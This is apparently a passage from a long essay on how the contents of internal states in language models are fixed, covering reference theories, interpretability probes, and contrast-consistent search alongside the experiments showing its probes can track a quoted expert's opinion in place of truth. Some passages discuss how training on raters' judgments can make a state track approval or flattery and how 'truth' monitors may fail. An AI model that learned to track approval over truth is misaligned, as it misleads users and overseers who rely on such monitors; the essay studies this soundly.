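If some principles are indispensable, failing one of them could be enough to rule out a candidate. A minimum of 0.4 for influence excludes B, and a minimum of 0.7 for new domains excludes A. Anyone who requires both must conclude that the network has no truth state.

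The ranking also depends on how the scores are scaled. Guessing would pass about half of the tests for accuracy, negation and new domains, so A's 0.60 on new domains is only slightly better than chance, whereas 0.50 for influence may be a large effect. We could rescale those three scores so that guessing earns 0, by replacing each score s with 2s − 1. With a weight of 0.4 on influence, A then scores 0.58 and B scores 0.60, so B wins with the same weights that previously favoured A.

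Measurement error is another reason for a margin. If each original score came from 200 independent tests, B's lead of 0.0125 under equal weights would have a standard error of about 0.019, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Whether people choose the weights to suit the answer

One objection to this example is that researchers can choose the weights to get the verdict they want. They can give influence more weight if they want A to be the truth state, or leave the weights equal if they want B. If they have no other reason for their choice, the calculation doesn't support the verdict.

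The history of science gives this objection some support. Papineau compares "caloric", an old word for heat considered as a fluid, with "electricity". Scientists originally took both to be fluids that flow between bodies, and later found that neither is. Yet we now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. Papineau doubts that any general principle explains the difference. He suspects that scientists kept a tradition's terms when they wanted to present themselves as continuing it, and dropped them when they wanted to break with it.

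He doesn't think this threatens the objectivity of science, because such a choice is only about how to use a word that earlier practice left vague. Two research groups could agree on every score in the example and disagree only about the label. That is reassuring as long as everyone sees the scores. But someone who relies on a monitor labelled "truth" may see only the label and assume that the monitor works on new subjects, even though the researchers gave that principle little weight.

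One reply is that the weights should come from how people use the word. Papineau describes a test in which we ask people what they would say if nothing turned out to fit certain assumptions about, for example, atoms. The assumptions help to define the word if people would conclude that there are no atoms, and not if they would say that atoms exist but are different from what we thought. If people are unsure, it is unsettled whether the assumptions belong to the definition. People's answers are evidence that doesn't depend on which candidate anyone prefers. But they give at best a rough order of importance, and in the example the verdict changes between weights of 0.25 and 0.30. Ordinary speakers have also rarely had reason to consider whether a truth state must influence what a network outputs.

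Another reply appeals to the purpose of the concept. Someone who wants to check statements on unfamiliar subjects has reason to give new domains more weight, and so to choose B, while someone who wants to change the network's answers has reason to choose A. Both choices are defensible, but that is a better reason to use two labels than one, just as physicists now distinguish proper mass from relativistic mass. A purpose can also help to weigh the principles about truth, but it can't replace them. A company that wants satisfied customers might find a state that tracks approval more useful than either candidate, but this would not make it a truth state.

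The most cautious reply is to accept only verdicts that hold under every reasonable choice of weights, threshold and margin. Papineau defends a similar idea about definitions. He divides the assumptions about a word into those that definitely help to define it, those that definitely don't, and those whose status is unsettled. If exactly one thing satisfies the definite assumptions, and it also satisfies the unsettled ones, the word has the same referent whether or not we count the unsettled ones as part of the definition. People who define the word somewhat differently can also refer to the same thing, if it satisfies each person's strictest definition and nothing else satisfies anyone's most lenient one.

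Papineau's example of a harmful case is "belief". Suppose the definition doesn't settle whether beliefs must have a certain internal causal structure, and that connectionist models, which explain thought through networks of simple connected units, show that no mental state has it. It would then be indeterminate whether there are any beliefs. Papineau doesn't accept the second supposition, but he thinks that if it were true, we would have to refine the definition, and nothing would make one refinement the right one.

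In the invented example, if reasonable weights on influence run from 0.25 to 0.40, neither "A is the referent" nor "B is the referent" holds across the whole range. Some other verdicts do. Suppose a third candidate, C, scores 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.20 on the four principles, in the order of the table. A and B both score higher than C on every principle, so no choice of weights can put C ahead of either.

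People can still argue about which weights are reasonable, and if the range is wide enough, few verdicts would hold across all of it. But it is harder to get a desired answer this way than by choosing a single set of weights. To defend A, a researcher would have to explain why nobody could reasonably treat the four principles as equally important.

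## Causal history, function and interpretation

All these ways of weighing principles assume that a word refers to something that fits its principles well. Saul Kripke denied this for names in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. If he was right, the candidate that fits best can be the wrong one, and something other than fit must connect a word with its referent. Philosophers have proposed that this connection depends on the word's history, the function of an internal state, or the interpretation that makes the best sense of a whole system.

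### Gödel, Schmidt and Twin Earth

Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually found the proof and died, and that his friend Gödel then got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Kripke thinks that, in this case, these people would plainly still be talking about Gödel and would believe something false about him. If "Gödel" referred to whoever fits what people believe about Gödel, they would be talking about Schmidt instead.

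Different weights or a lower threshold would not help, because for someone with only this one belief, Schmidt scores 1 and Gödel scores 0 whatever the weights. Lewis introduced near misses for cases where nothing fits perfectly, but here Schmidt fits perfectly and the name "Gödel" still does not refer to him.

People can also refer to someone when they know almost nothing about them. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, describes a woman, Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. This is all she has heard about him, and it is false. Yet if she then asks whether Obama is still alive, she is asking about Obama.

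Not everyone agrees with Kripke about Schmidt. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), Machery and colleagues gave similar stories to students in the United States and Hong Kong. The American students gave Kripke's answer more often than not, while the students in Hong Kong usually answered that the name refers to whoever fits the description. Most philosophers of language still accept Kripke's verdict, but the survey is a reason not to rely on it alone.

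Hilary Putnam made a related argument about words for substances in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined a planet, *Twin Earth*, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two apart. An Englishman and his double on Twin Earth would then have accepted all the same commonplaces about "water", such as that it falls as rain and quenches thirst. But Putnam holds that the Englishman's word referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, so two people can accept exactly the same principles and refer to different things.

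A defender of principles can answer that the list is incomplete, because people take "water" to mean the liquid *around here* that falls as rain, and "here" picks out a different place on each planet. This answer makes the method work for "water", but only by adding a principle about the speaker's surroundings.

Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment can be applied to networks. Suppose that engineers on the two planets each train a network, that their training texts happen to match letter for letter and never mention chemistry, and that the networks end up with the same weights. Every probe and intervention would then give the same result on both. If Putnam is right, one network's "water" state is about H₂O and the other's is about XYZ, so we could not tell which is which by examining the networks alone.

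It's less clear how far such arguments apply beyond names and substances. Truth, unlike a substance, presumably has no hidden chemical composition. People might be wrong about much of what they believe about deception, such as that liars avoid eye contact, but a property that had nothing to do with misleading anyone would hardly count as deception. Philosophers have also constructed Twin Earth cases for moral words, and these are relevant to "harm".

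### How a name might reach a network

Kripke sketched an alternative in which someone introduces a name by pointing at a thing or describing it, and others hear the name and pass it on. A speaker later in this chain refers to whatever was originally named. Someone who knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist, and couldn't tell him from Gell-Mann, still refers to Feynman when using the name.

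In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. A model's input is only text, but the people who wrote "Gödel" in its training documents were using a name that leads back to the man. When the model produces the name, it may be one more link in the chain. A chatbot might also pick up a name from its user, such as the name of her new dog. Koch notes that, for most current models, this borrowed reference would last only for that conversation, because developers don't add the conversation to the training data.

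Kripke adds a requirement that could exclude language models. To borrow a name's reference, the hearer must intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so they are no longer talking about the emperor. Mallory objects that a model doesn't intend to repeat anything, so whatever links its output to its training text is not the kind of chain Kripke describes.

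Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question of intentions open. Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no intentions, but still thinks that the names they use refer. The aardvark's owner fails to borrow the name's reference because he intends to use the name differently. Perhaps, then, a borrower only needs to lack such a contrary intention, as a model without intentions would. But that can't be enough by itself, because a random letter generator also lacks contrary intentions, and Koch denies that it produces an English sentence if it happens to print "Kripke was a philosopher". The difference must lie in training, which makes the model's use of a name depend on how people used it.

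In their reply, *On the Referential Capacity of Language Models* (2024), Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accept Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion for a narrow class of expressions but warn against extending it to reference in general. Their warning matters for labels such as "truth" and "harm", which aren't names and weren't introduced by pointing at a person.

Suppose a network has an internal direction on which activations score high whenever a text concerns Gödel, whether the text calls him "Gödel", "the great logician" or "he". The network acquired this direction because people wrote about a particular man. On a causal theory, the direction is about that man, even if Schmidt did everything the network associates with it.

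A truth direction is harder to treat this way, because more than one cause in its history could be its referent. The facts influenced what writers believed, their beliefs influenced what they wrote, and their text shaped the network. For a name, the original naming fixes which link in the chain is the referent. No such event took place for the direction, so its causal history alone doesn't settle whether it is about the facts or the writers' beliefs.

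The *label* "the truth direction" was introduced in roughly that way, when researchers found a direction and gave it that name. In an example Kripke borrows from John Stuart Mill, the town of Dartmouth would still be called Dartmouth if the river Dart changed course and no longer met the sea there. If "the truth direction" works like "Dartmouth", it names that direction whatever the direction tracks, and researchers can keep using the name without error. But anyone who buys a monitor labelled "truth" will take the word as a description, and the label's causal history doesn't make that description correct.

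### The sceptics' case

Some critics think there is no reference to explain. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), imagine two people stranded on separate islands who write to each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns, from the patterns alone, to predict each person's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of them itself. It might handle small talk well, but Bender and Koller argue that it can't know what "coconut" means, because it has never seen a coconut and can't connect the word with anything on land. They think a language model is in the same position, and that its output looks meaningful because readers, who are used to finding a writer's intention behind words, supply one.

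The sceptics are right that fluent text proves little by itself, but it is less clear that a word's user must be able to recognise what the word stands for. Koch points out that the description theory makes the same demand of speakers, and that Kripke's examples count against it. Someone who can't tell Feynman from Gell-Mann would fail the octopus test for "Feynman", but on Kripke's account they can still use the name to refer to Feynman.

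Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answer the sceptics differently in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They hold that a concept gets much of its meaning from its *conceptual role*, or how it relates to other concepts. Grasping "coconut" is largely a matter of connecting it with palms, shells, milk and being hard to open, and a network can have states related in these ways. They conclude that finding out whether a model's words have meaning requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, because its architecture, training data and training objective alone can't settle the question.

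This is close to the method of core principles, since both identify a concept by its place in a pattern. They also share a weakness, because the two "water" states in the Twin Earth networks have exactly the same conceptual role but, if Putnam is right, different referents. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they claim only that there is meaning without reference. Their reply therefore helps us choose which state to label "water" or "truth", but it helps much less in determining what that state is about.

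### Function

*Teleosemantic* theories hold that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. On most of these theories, a state's function depends on its history. Suppose that a certain kind of brain activity in ancestral frogs carried information about flies, and that the frogs left more descendants because of it. The same activity in a frog today then has the function of carrying information about flies. This function provides a standard of correctness, which correlation alone does not. If a pellet thrown past the frog triggers the activity, the activity misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

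*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026) applies a theory of this type to language models. It sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. First, the state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long and indirect chain. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying this information helped the system succeed.

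Text from human writers can meet the requirement about information. People learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and diagrams, and we still take their thoughts to be about quarks and ancient cities. The requirement about selection is harder to meet, because a model that only predicts text succeeds when it gets the next token right, and whether it does depends on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore relies on *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If developers reward accurate answers, success depends on what the world is like. Some internal states then persist through training partly because they carry information about the world, so they acquire the function of carrying it.

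Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that text prediction can be enough to fix reference in some domains. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the board game Othello, and probes could then read the state of the board from its activations. When the researchers changed an activation so that a black tile on one square read as white, the network made moves that suited the changed board. Keeping track of the board helps to predict the next move, so training would favor states that do so. Games have strict rules, though, and it's an open question how much of ordinary text would train a network to track its subject matter in the same way. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A network that takes in pixels may represent only patterns of pixels, unless training selected its states for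 representing something more.

Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, maintains that the problem remains unsolved. One difficulty is that fine-tuning rewards accuracy only indirectly, by rewarding answers that raters mark as accurate. Being marked as accurate was the rival property hardest to separate from truth. Whenever raters prefer the less accurate of two answers, their judgment, rather than truth, predicts the reward.

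Whether the raters' mistakes affect a state's function depends on the kind of mistake. If they were random slips, no state could come to predict them, and it's natural to say that training selected the state for tracking truth. If the raters regularly preferred answers that flattered them, a state could come to track that preference, and its function would then be at least partly to track approval. So on a theory of function, a direction that came out of training for accuracy doesn't automatically have "truth" as its content. To determine its content, we need to know whether the raters' mistakes were random or systematic.

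*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that AI systems are artifacts, whose functions come from what people design, deploy and use them to do rather than from how they were trained. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering factual questions is its function, even if its developers only trained it to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does to contribute to that task, even if nobody involved knows about the component. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so forming those plates was the minerals' function.

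The argument for this view is that interpretability researchers mostly want to know how a component helps or harms a system's performance on its present task, and training may have stabilised the component for something else. But the view also implies that a state's content can change when nothing inside the network does, which is harder to accept. If a company moves the same network from answering medical questions to keeping customers talking, a state that helped it answer accurately might now help it win approval, and its content would then be different. A defender could reply that the content should change, since what counts as a malfunction has changed too.

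Donald Davidson's *swampman* thought experiment separates the two kinds of function more clearly. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a living man. The AI equivalent is a network whose random initial weights happen to equal those of a trained chatbot. If functions come from training, this network's states represent nothing, because training didn't select them. If functions come from deployment, the states have content as soon as a company deploys the network.

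Experimenters usually test a network without knowing its full history. Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), gives three conditions for an activation to represent a property. The activation must carry *information* about the property, the system must *use* that information in its task, and *misrepresentation* must be possible. In the case of a truth direction, a probe can test whether activations carry information about truth. Researchers can test for use by removing that information and seeing whether the network does worse at its task. To test for misrepresentation, they can shift the activation for a true statement until the probe reads it as false, and check whether the network behaves as if the statement were false.

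These conditions require more than a successful probe, and many directions would probably fail them. But a direction that tracked common belief could meet all three conditions for representing truth if the test statements included no popular errors. The test for misrepresentation also presupposes a standard, because we can call the shifted activation *wrong* about a statement only if we already take it to be about truth.

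### Interpretation of the whole system

Davidson and Lewis began with the whole system rather than its parts. Davidson asked in 1973 how someone could work out what a stranger believes and means, starting from nothing, and called this *radical interpretation*. Lewis restated the problem a year later: given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, find his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, whereas Lewis's can also use facts about what is inside Karl's head.

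Too many interpretations fit any body of evidence. For example, bizarre beliefs combined with equally bizarre desires could explain Karl's ordinary behaviour. Davidson and Lewis both exclude such readings with a principle of *charity*. Davidson prefers readings on which Karl is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis prefers readings on which Karl believes what he *ought* to believe, given the evidence he has had. By Lewis's standard, an interpreter should take a man raised by flat-earthers on an isolated farm to believe that the Earth is flat.

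The two kinds of charity lead to different interpretations of the network's state when every training book misdates a battle. An interpreter who only wanted the state to be right as often as possible would say that it represents what the books support. An interpreter who follows Lewis has no such motive, because a reasonable believer with only those books would also get the date wrong. This interpreter can say that the state represents the facts and is mistaken about this date.

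Lewis called the interpretation of Karl an imaginary task because nobody knows all the physical facts about a person. The equivalent task for AI systems is becoming practical, because researchers can record every weight and activation. Chalmers proposes a long-term project called *thought logging*, in which a second system would use these computational facts and facts about the environment to list the first system's beliefs and goals, and how likely it takes various things to be. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move would win, and then the new goal of making that move.

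Such a log requires more than labels for concepts. If the states for "earthquake" and "city" are both active, the system might be predicting an earthquake in the city, ruling one out, or (in principle) trying to cause one. Chalmers therefore distinguishes concepts from *propositions*, which can be true or false, and propositions from the *attitudes* that a system takes to them, such as belief and desire. Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress from concepts to propositions. They trained separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which of them the network has bound together, so that they could read off "Greg lives in Italy" rather than just "Greg" and "Italy". Attitudes other than belief have received much less attention. They may matter most for a direction labelled "harm", since it could be active both when a system predicts an injury and when it aims to cause one.

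Probes and interventions can be seen as relying on two different principles about content. Probes rely on *information*, the principle that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Interventions rely on *use*, the principle that a state represents something if it drives behaviour directed at that thing. Chalmers thinks that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those concepts, but it often leaves several contents possible. Truth is among the most abstract concepts, which suggests that a truth probe needs support from evidence about use.

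Interpreters also consider how widely a supposed belief affects a system's behavior. Meng and colleagues (2022) found activations in the middle layers of a language model that seemed to store the location of the Eiffel Tower. They edited the model so that it would complete a sentence about the tower's location with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The edited model then advised visitors to fly to Rome, which looks like a change of belief. But in later tests, which Chalmers reviews, such models did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally give both responses. An interpreter might conclude that the edit changed a habit connected with certain words rather than anything that should be called a belief.

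### What "high risk" means for Lucie

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever discuss SmartCredit, a network that a bank uses to assess loan applicants. Its output for one applicant, Lucie, is "high risk". What makes this output about her risk of not repaying, rather than about something else or nothing at all?

The answer makes a difference if we add some invented details. The developers trained SmartCredit to predict defaults in the bank's records, and the bank records a default whenever a collection agency reports one. In most places the agency reports borrowers after three late payments, but in Lucie's district it does so after one. Lucie will make one late payment and then repay the loan in full. The agency will report her, so the bank will record a default even though she won't have defaulted in any ordinary sense.

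| What fixes the content | What "high risk" is about | The verdict on Lucie |
|---|---|---|
| Core principles about lending | failing to repay | wrong |
| Causal history of the words | failing to repay | wrong |
| Function from training | being reported | right |
| Function from deployment | failing to repay | wrong |
| Interpretation that maximises truth | being reported | right |
| Interpretation by Lewis's charity | failing to repay | wrong but reasonable |
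| Nothing (the sceptics) | nothing, until someone reads it | neither |

Bankers hold that high-risk borrowers often fail to repay and that lenders should charge them more. The property that best fits these principles is a high probability of not repaying. The developers took the phrase "high risk" from bankers, so its causal history leads to the same property, and the bank deploys SmartCredit to find people who won't repay. On all these accounts, the output is wrong about Lucie. But training rewarded the network's internal score for predicting reports, and the agency's habits in her district were systematic, so training could make the score track them. On a theory of selected functions, the score represents the chance of a report, and it is correct about Lucie's chance.

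Some of this disagreement disappears once we separate the words on the screen from the internal state that produces them. The words can be wrong about Lucie even when the internal score is right about the agency, just as an accurate thermometer misleads people if its case is labelled "humidity". Lucie has a complaint either way, because the manager reads the words. An engineer repairing the system needs to know about the score, because the fault lies in the records and more training on them would not remove it.

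Cappelen and Dever favour an external account, on which content depends on more than the system's own internal processing. They think existing theories include too much human psychology, such as Kripke's requirement about intentions, and that we should remove these features before applying the theories to AI. On such an account, SmartCredit's output "high risk" can have a definite meaning even if nobody can explain how the system computes it.

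### Whether the views conflict

Lewis agreed that Kripke had refuted the description theory on which a name refers to whoever did certain famous deeds. In *Naming the Colours* (1997) he argued that a better description theory survives. The description that goes with "Gödel" might be roughly "the person at the origin of the chain through which I acquired this name". Gödel fits that description, and Schmidt doesn't. This view, *causal descriptivism*, treats the causal link as one more principle on the list.

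Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny reply in *Language and Reality* that the description is then redundant. If Gödel is at the origin of the chain, that is enough to make the name refer to him, whether or not the speaker has ever thought about chains. If no chain exists, describing one won't create it. And most speakers, children included, have never formulated a theory of reference. Descriptivists such as Frank Jackson answer that people reveal the description in how they judge cases like Schmidt's, even if they can't state it.

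This dispute matters less than it seems to for deciding which state deserves a label. Researchers can add a causal principle to their list for "truth", for example that a state should score a statement highly because of evidence that ultimately depends on the facts. Writing the principle down doesn't make a candidate satisfy it, so any state that does satisfy it has the causal link Devitt and Sterelny ask for.

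They have a better case on what the state is about. It would be strange to require a network to contain a description of its own training before its states could refer to anything. A frog's internal states can presumably be about flies even though the frog has no theory of flies. If causal links or functions give internal states their content, they probably do so without any accompanying description.

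Interpretation is not much of an alternative to core principles either. Lewis thought that the rules for interpreting a person, including charity, are commonplaces from our ordinary theory of people about how beliefs and desires relate to evidence and action. Radical interpretation is therefore close to applying the Ramsey–Lewis method to a whole person at once. A brain state then counts as a person's belief that it is raining if it fills the role of that belief in the best interpretation of that person.

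Disagreement about the role of history is harder to resolve. A network whose random weights happen to match those of a trained network satisfies every principle about truth that the trained one does, unless one of the principles concerns origins. A theory that bases content on selected functions implies that the random network's states are about nothing. This matters little to someone who needs a lie detector, since the two networks will behave identically from now on. One could label the same state "truth" in both networks and still deny that it has any content in the random one.

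Real networks have a training history, which is useful evidence even for someone who thinks it plays no part in fixing content. If raters were instructed to reward confident answers, for example, confidently worded falsehoods are the statements most likely to distinguish a state that tracks truth from one that tracks raters' approval.

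## Searching a network for whatever satisfies the principles

Choosing between two given candidates for "truth" is fairly easy, but in a real network nobody gives us the candidates. A layer with a few thousand numbers per activation has infinitely many directions, and any of them might represent truth. We can use the core principles to search them. We write down what a truth state should do, measure how far each direction departs from that, and keep the direction that departs least.

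Kaarel Hänni described this approach in 2023 on behalf of a small group of researchers, and pointed out that it resembles *Ramsification*, the step in which Ramsey and Lewis replace new words with variables.

### From relations to a loss

Hänni illustrates Ramsification with a toy theory of three claims: electrons have charge, charged things tickle people, and electrons cause lightning. Suppose nobody knows yet what "electron" and "charge" mean. We then choose the meanings that make the claims false in as few cases as possible.

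If we can choose any meaning at all, some contrived one will probably make all three claims true without having anything to do with electrons. Hänni therefore proposes choosing only among the features that a trained network has learned. A network that predicts text well has presumably learned to track things that matter to the text, so its features should include plenty of reasonable concepts.

To run such a search, researchers turn each relation into an equation and add up how far a candidate is from satisfying each one. The total, called the *loss*, is zero for a perfect candidate and grows with every violation. Nobody has a complete list of a network's features, so researchers search over all directions at one layer, including many that don't correspond to anything. They start from a random direction and adjust it in small steps that lower the loss.

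Hänni learned about Ramsification from a talk by June Ku and knew of no other presentation that allowed for error, though Lewis had allowed for near misses in 1970. Ku's project is much more ambitious. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku's introduction to it, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the human brains in it. The first stage looks for a decision algorithm whose steps match the causal processes in a brain and which gives the most compact account of the brain's behaviour. This identifies which states play the roles of beliefs and values, but not yet what they are about.

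Ku holds that the states of the simplest systems refer only to those systems' own sensory states. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, Ku says that a system's states are about an external thing if contents like "the cause of this sensory state" explain its reasoning better than "this sensory state" does. Ku calls this approach neo-descriptivist and contrasts it with causal theories of reference.

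Hänni's group, which included Ku, applied something like the first stage to language models, working with a few concepts at a time instead of a whole mind. Their method therefore addresses the labelling question but does not answer the content question.

### Probability, preference and energy

The same method should work for any concept with enough known relations. Hänni gives several examples, most of which the group had not yet tested.

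One is probability. If the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and the probability of rain with wind is 0.2, then coherence requires the probability of rain without wind to be 0.5. A search could look for a direction whose scores add up in this way. Hänni worries that a language model may misread the statements, since "p and q" and "if p, then q" are easy to confuse in ordinary language. Starting with simple statements, such as claims about the heights of famous buildings, might be safer.

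An ideal agent's preferences also obey rules. Economists use the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which concern choices between lotteries. One axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is that someone who prefers A to B still prefers A if we mix both with the same chance of a third outcome. We could show a network pairs of lotteries and search for a feature that ranks them in line with the axioms.

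But Hänni notes that the expected value of any quantity produces such a ranking. Suppose the lotteries are over holidays, and a feature ranks them by expected rainfall. This ranking obeys every axiom even if the agent doesn't care about rain, because the axioms describe the form of a preference and leave open what the agent prefers. Hänni suggests prompting or fine-tuning the network so that its preferences become more prominent than its other features, which might help but isn't guaranteed to.

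A third example comes from physics. If a network predicts how a physical system moves, we can look for a feature that stays constant during the motion but differs between systems. Energy and momentum both fit this description, and so does energy plus twice the momentum. Hänni asks whether the search would find the familiar quantities or only mixtures of them.

### Contrast-consistent search

Hänni's main example was *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a search for truth that Burns, Ye and colleagues had already run in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS uses no information about which statements are true.

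The method starts from yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and answers each both ways to give a pair of texts, x⁺ ("Are cats mammals? Yes") and x⁻ ("Are cats mammals? No"). One text in each pair is right, but the method uses no labels marking which. The researchers run both texts through the network and record an activation for each.

The two activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". This is a problem because exactly one text in each pair ends in "Yes", just as exactly one is true. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. Both groups then have an average of zero, so no direction can separate them by their averages.

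Next they look for a direction θ and a constant b that turn an adjusted activation x into a probability:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Two principles about truth guide the search. The first is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The *consistency loss* measures violations of it:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

By itself this would permit a useless solution in which every text gets 0.5. The *confidence loss* therefore penalises a pair unless at least one of its two probabilities is close to 0:

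min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Burns and colleagues interpret it as the law of excluded middle. The method adds the two losses and averages the sum over all pairs.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

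The third row is a little troubling. If a network has no information about whether Julius Caesar died with an even number of hairs, 0.5 is the right probability for each answer, yet the confidence loss penalizes it.

To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and answers "yes" if the average is above 0.5. But the first two rows of the table have the same loss, so the method can't distinguish a direction for truth from a direction for falsehood. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate. They also described a way to settle this without labels, using the conjunction principle. If two statements p and q fall on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so "p and q" must also be false. The side "p and q" falls on is therefore the false side. This works only if the network represents the truth of conjunctions properly.

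In tests on six language models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, excluding one model that had trained on most of these sets. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance their answers, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on labelled answers reached 83.7 per cent. Directions found on one task tended to work on others, although Levinstein and Herrmann later found failures on negated statements.

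In one test, absurd answers preceded the question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. The model seems to have represented the right answer even when it gave a wrong one, but Burns and colleagues found similar effects when the preceding answers were correct, so the strange prefix may simply have confused the model.

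These models are small and old by now, and their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but one comparison in the paper still matters. Burns and colleagues also applied *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, to the differences between the activations in each pair. This method uses neither of the two losses, and it was right 70.1 per cent of the time. If a method that ignores the consistency loss does almost as well, the principle about negation may contribute little to accuracy.

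### Every yes-or-no feature passes

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth were likely to satisfy these principles. A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the principles perfectly.

Let h be any rule that assigns 1 ("yes") or 0 ("no") to each question. For example, h might be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. This rule gives "yes" for "Are cats mammals?" and "no" for "Are lions mammals?". Now define a probe that gives x⁺ the value h and x⁻ the value 1 − h. The consistency loss is:

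[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible, and this probe's answers are the values of h. So every possible set of answers has a probe with zero loss, although only one set is right.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Take any probe, choose any set of answers, and replace p with 1 − p for both texts wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one. The loss stays the same. (This needs a small correction to the confidence loss, which treats two high probabilities more harshly than two low ones for no good reason, as the last two rows of the table show.)

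The proof shows that these probes exist, but not that a search over directions will find them, or even that a direction can express them. No network is likely to have a direction for having an even number of letters, for example. If there are more dimensions than training texts, some direction will fit nearly any set of answers to the training questions, but most such directions would give random answers to new ones. Since CCS does much better than chance on new questions, it must be finding something that the network represents.

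The proof removes the reason for thinking that the search must find truth. Every probe in the family satisfies the stated principles equally well, so something else must determine which one the search finds. According to Farquhar and colleagues, that is whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

### Banana, shed and Alice

They tested this by adding a prominent feature that had nothing to do with the right answer. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the network was Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy then fell to chance, 50 per cent, for CCS and two other methods that use no labels. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews with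 100 per cent accuracy.

Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a direction for "Banana" alone would give them the same score and fail the consistency test. A direction that passes must depend on both the label and the added word, for example by giving a high score to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". The network evidently computes such combinations, even though they are useless for judging films.

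A real data set is unlikely to have the word "banana" inserted at random, but it may well contain opinions. In the next experiment, the text introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated her opinion of the review. The researchers had chosen this opinion at random. The probes again failed to classify the review, but they accurately predicted Alice's opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid claiming that they found a representation of Alice's beliefs, because a simpler explanation fits equally well. Alice's opinion and the final answer each contain the word "positive" or "negative", so the direction may only encode whether the two words match.

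In the third experiment, Alice's opinion on the final question had to be inferred from the text. The text gave a few examples of Alice sorting passages by topic and explained that she dislikes capitalism, so she always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. On new passages about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, though they did relatively well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answers here.

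A model fine-tuned to follow instructions was less affected by the added words, and it followed Alice's stated opinion clearly only when the text repeated that opinion several times. Its probes also stayed accurate when her opinion was only implied. Fine-tuning may make the right answer more prominent, but the principles don't guarantee this, so anyone using the method would have to know in advance that it is true of their model.

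One could try to fix the search by adding more principles, for example about conjunction or probability. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to remove silly features such as "Banana" but not features for what other people believe. Tracking the opinions of political parties, religions and famous people would help a network predict text from the internet. Each set of opinions can be as consistent as the truth, so many internal states may satisfy the same principles.

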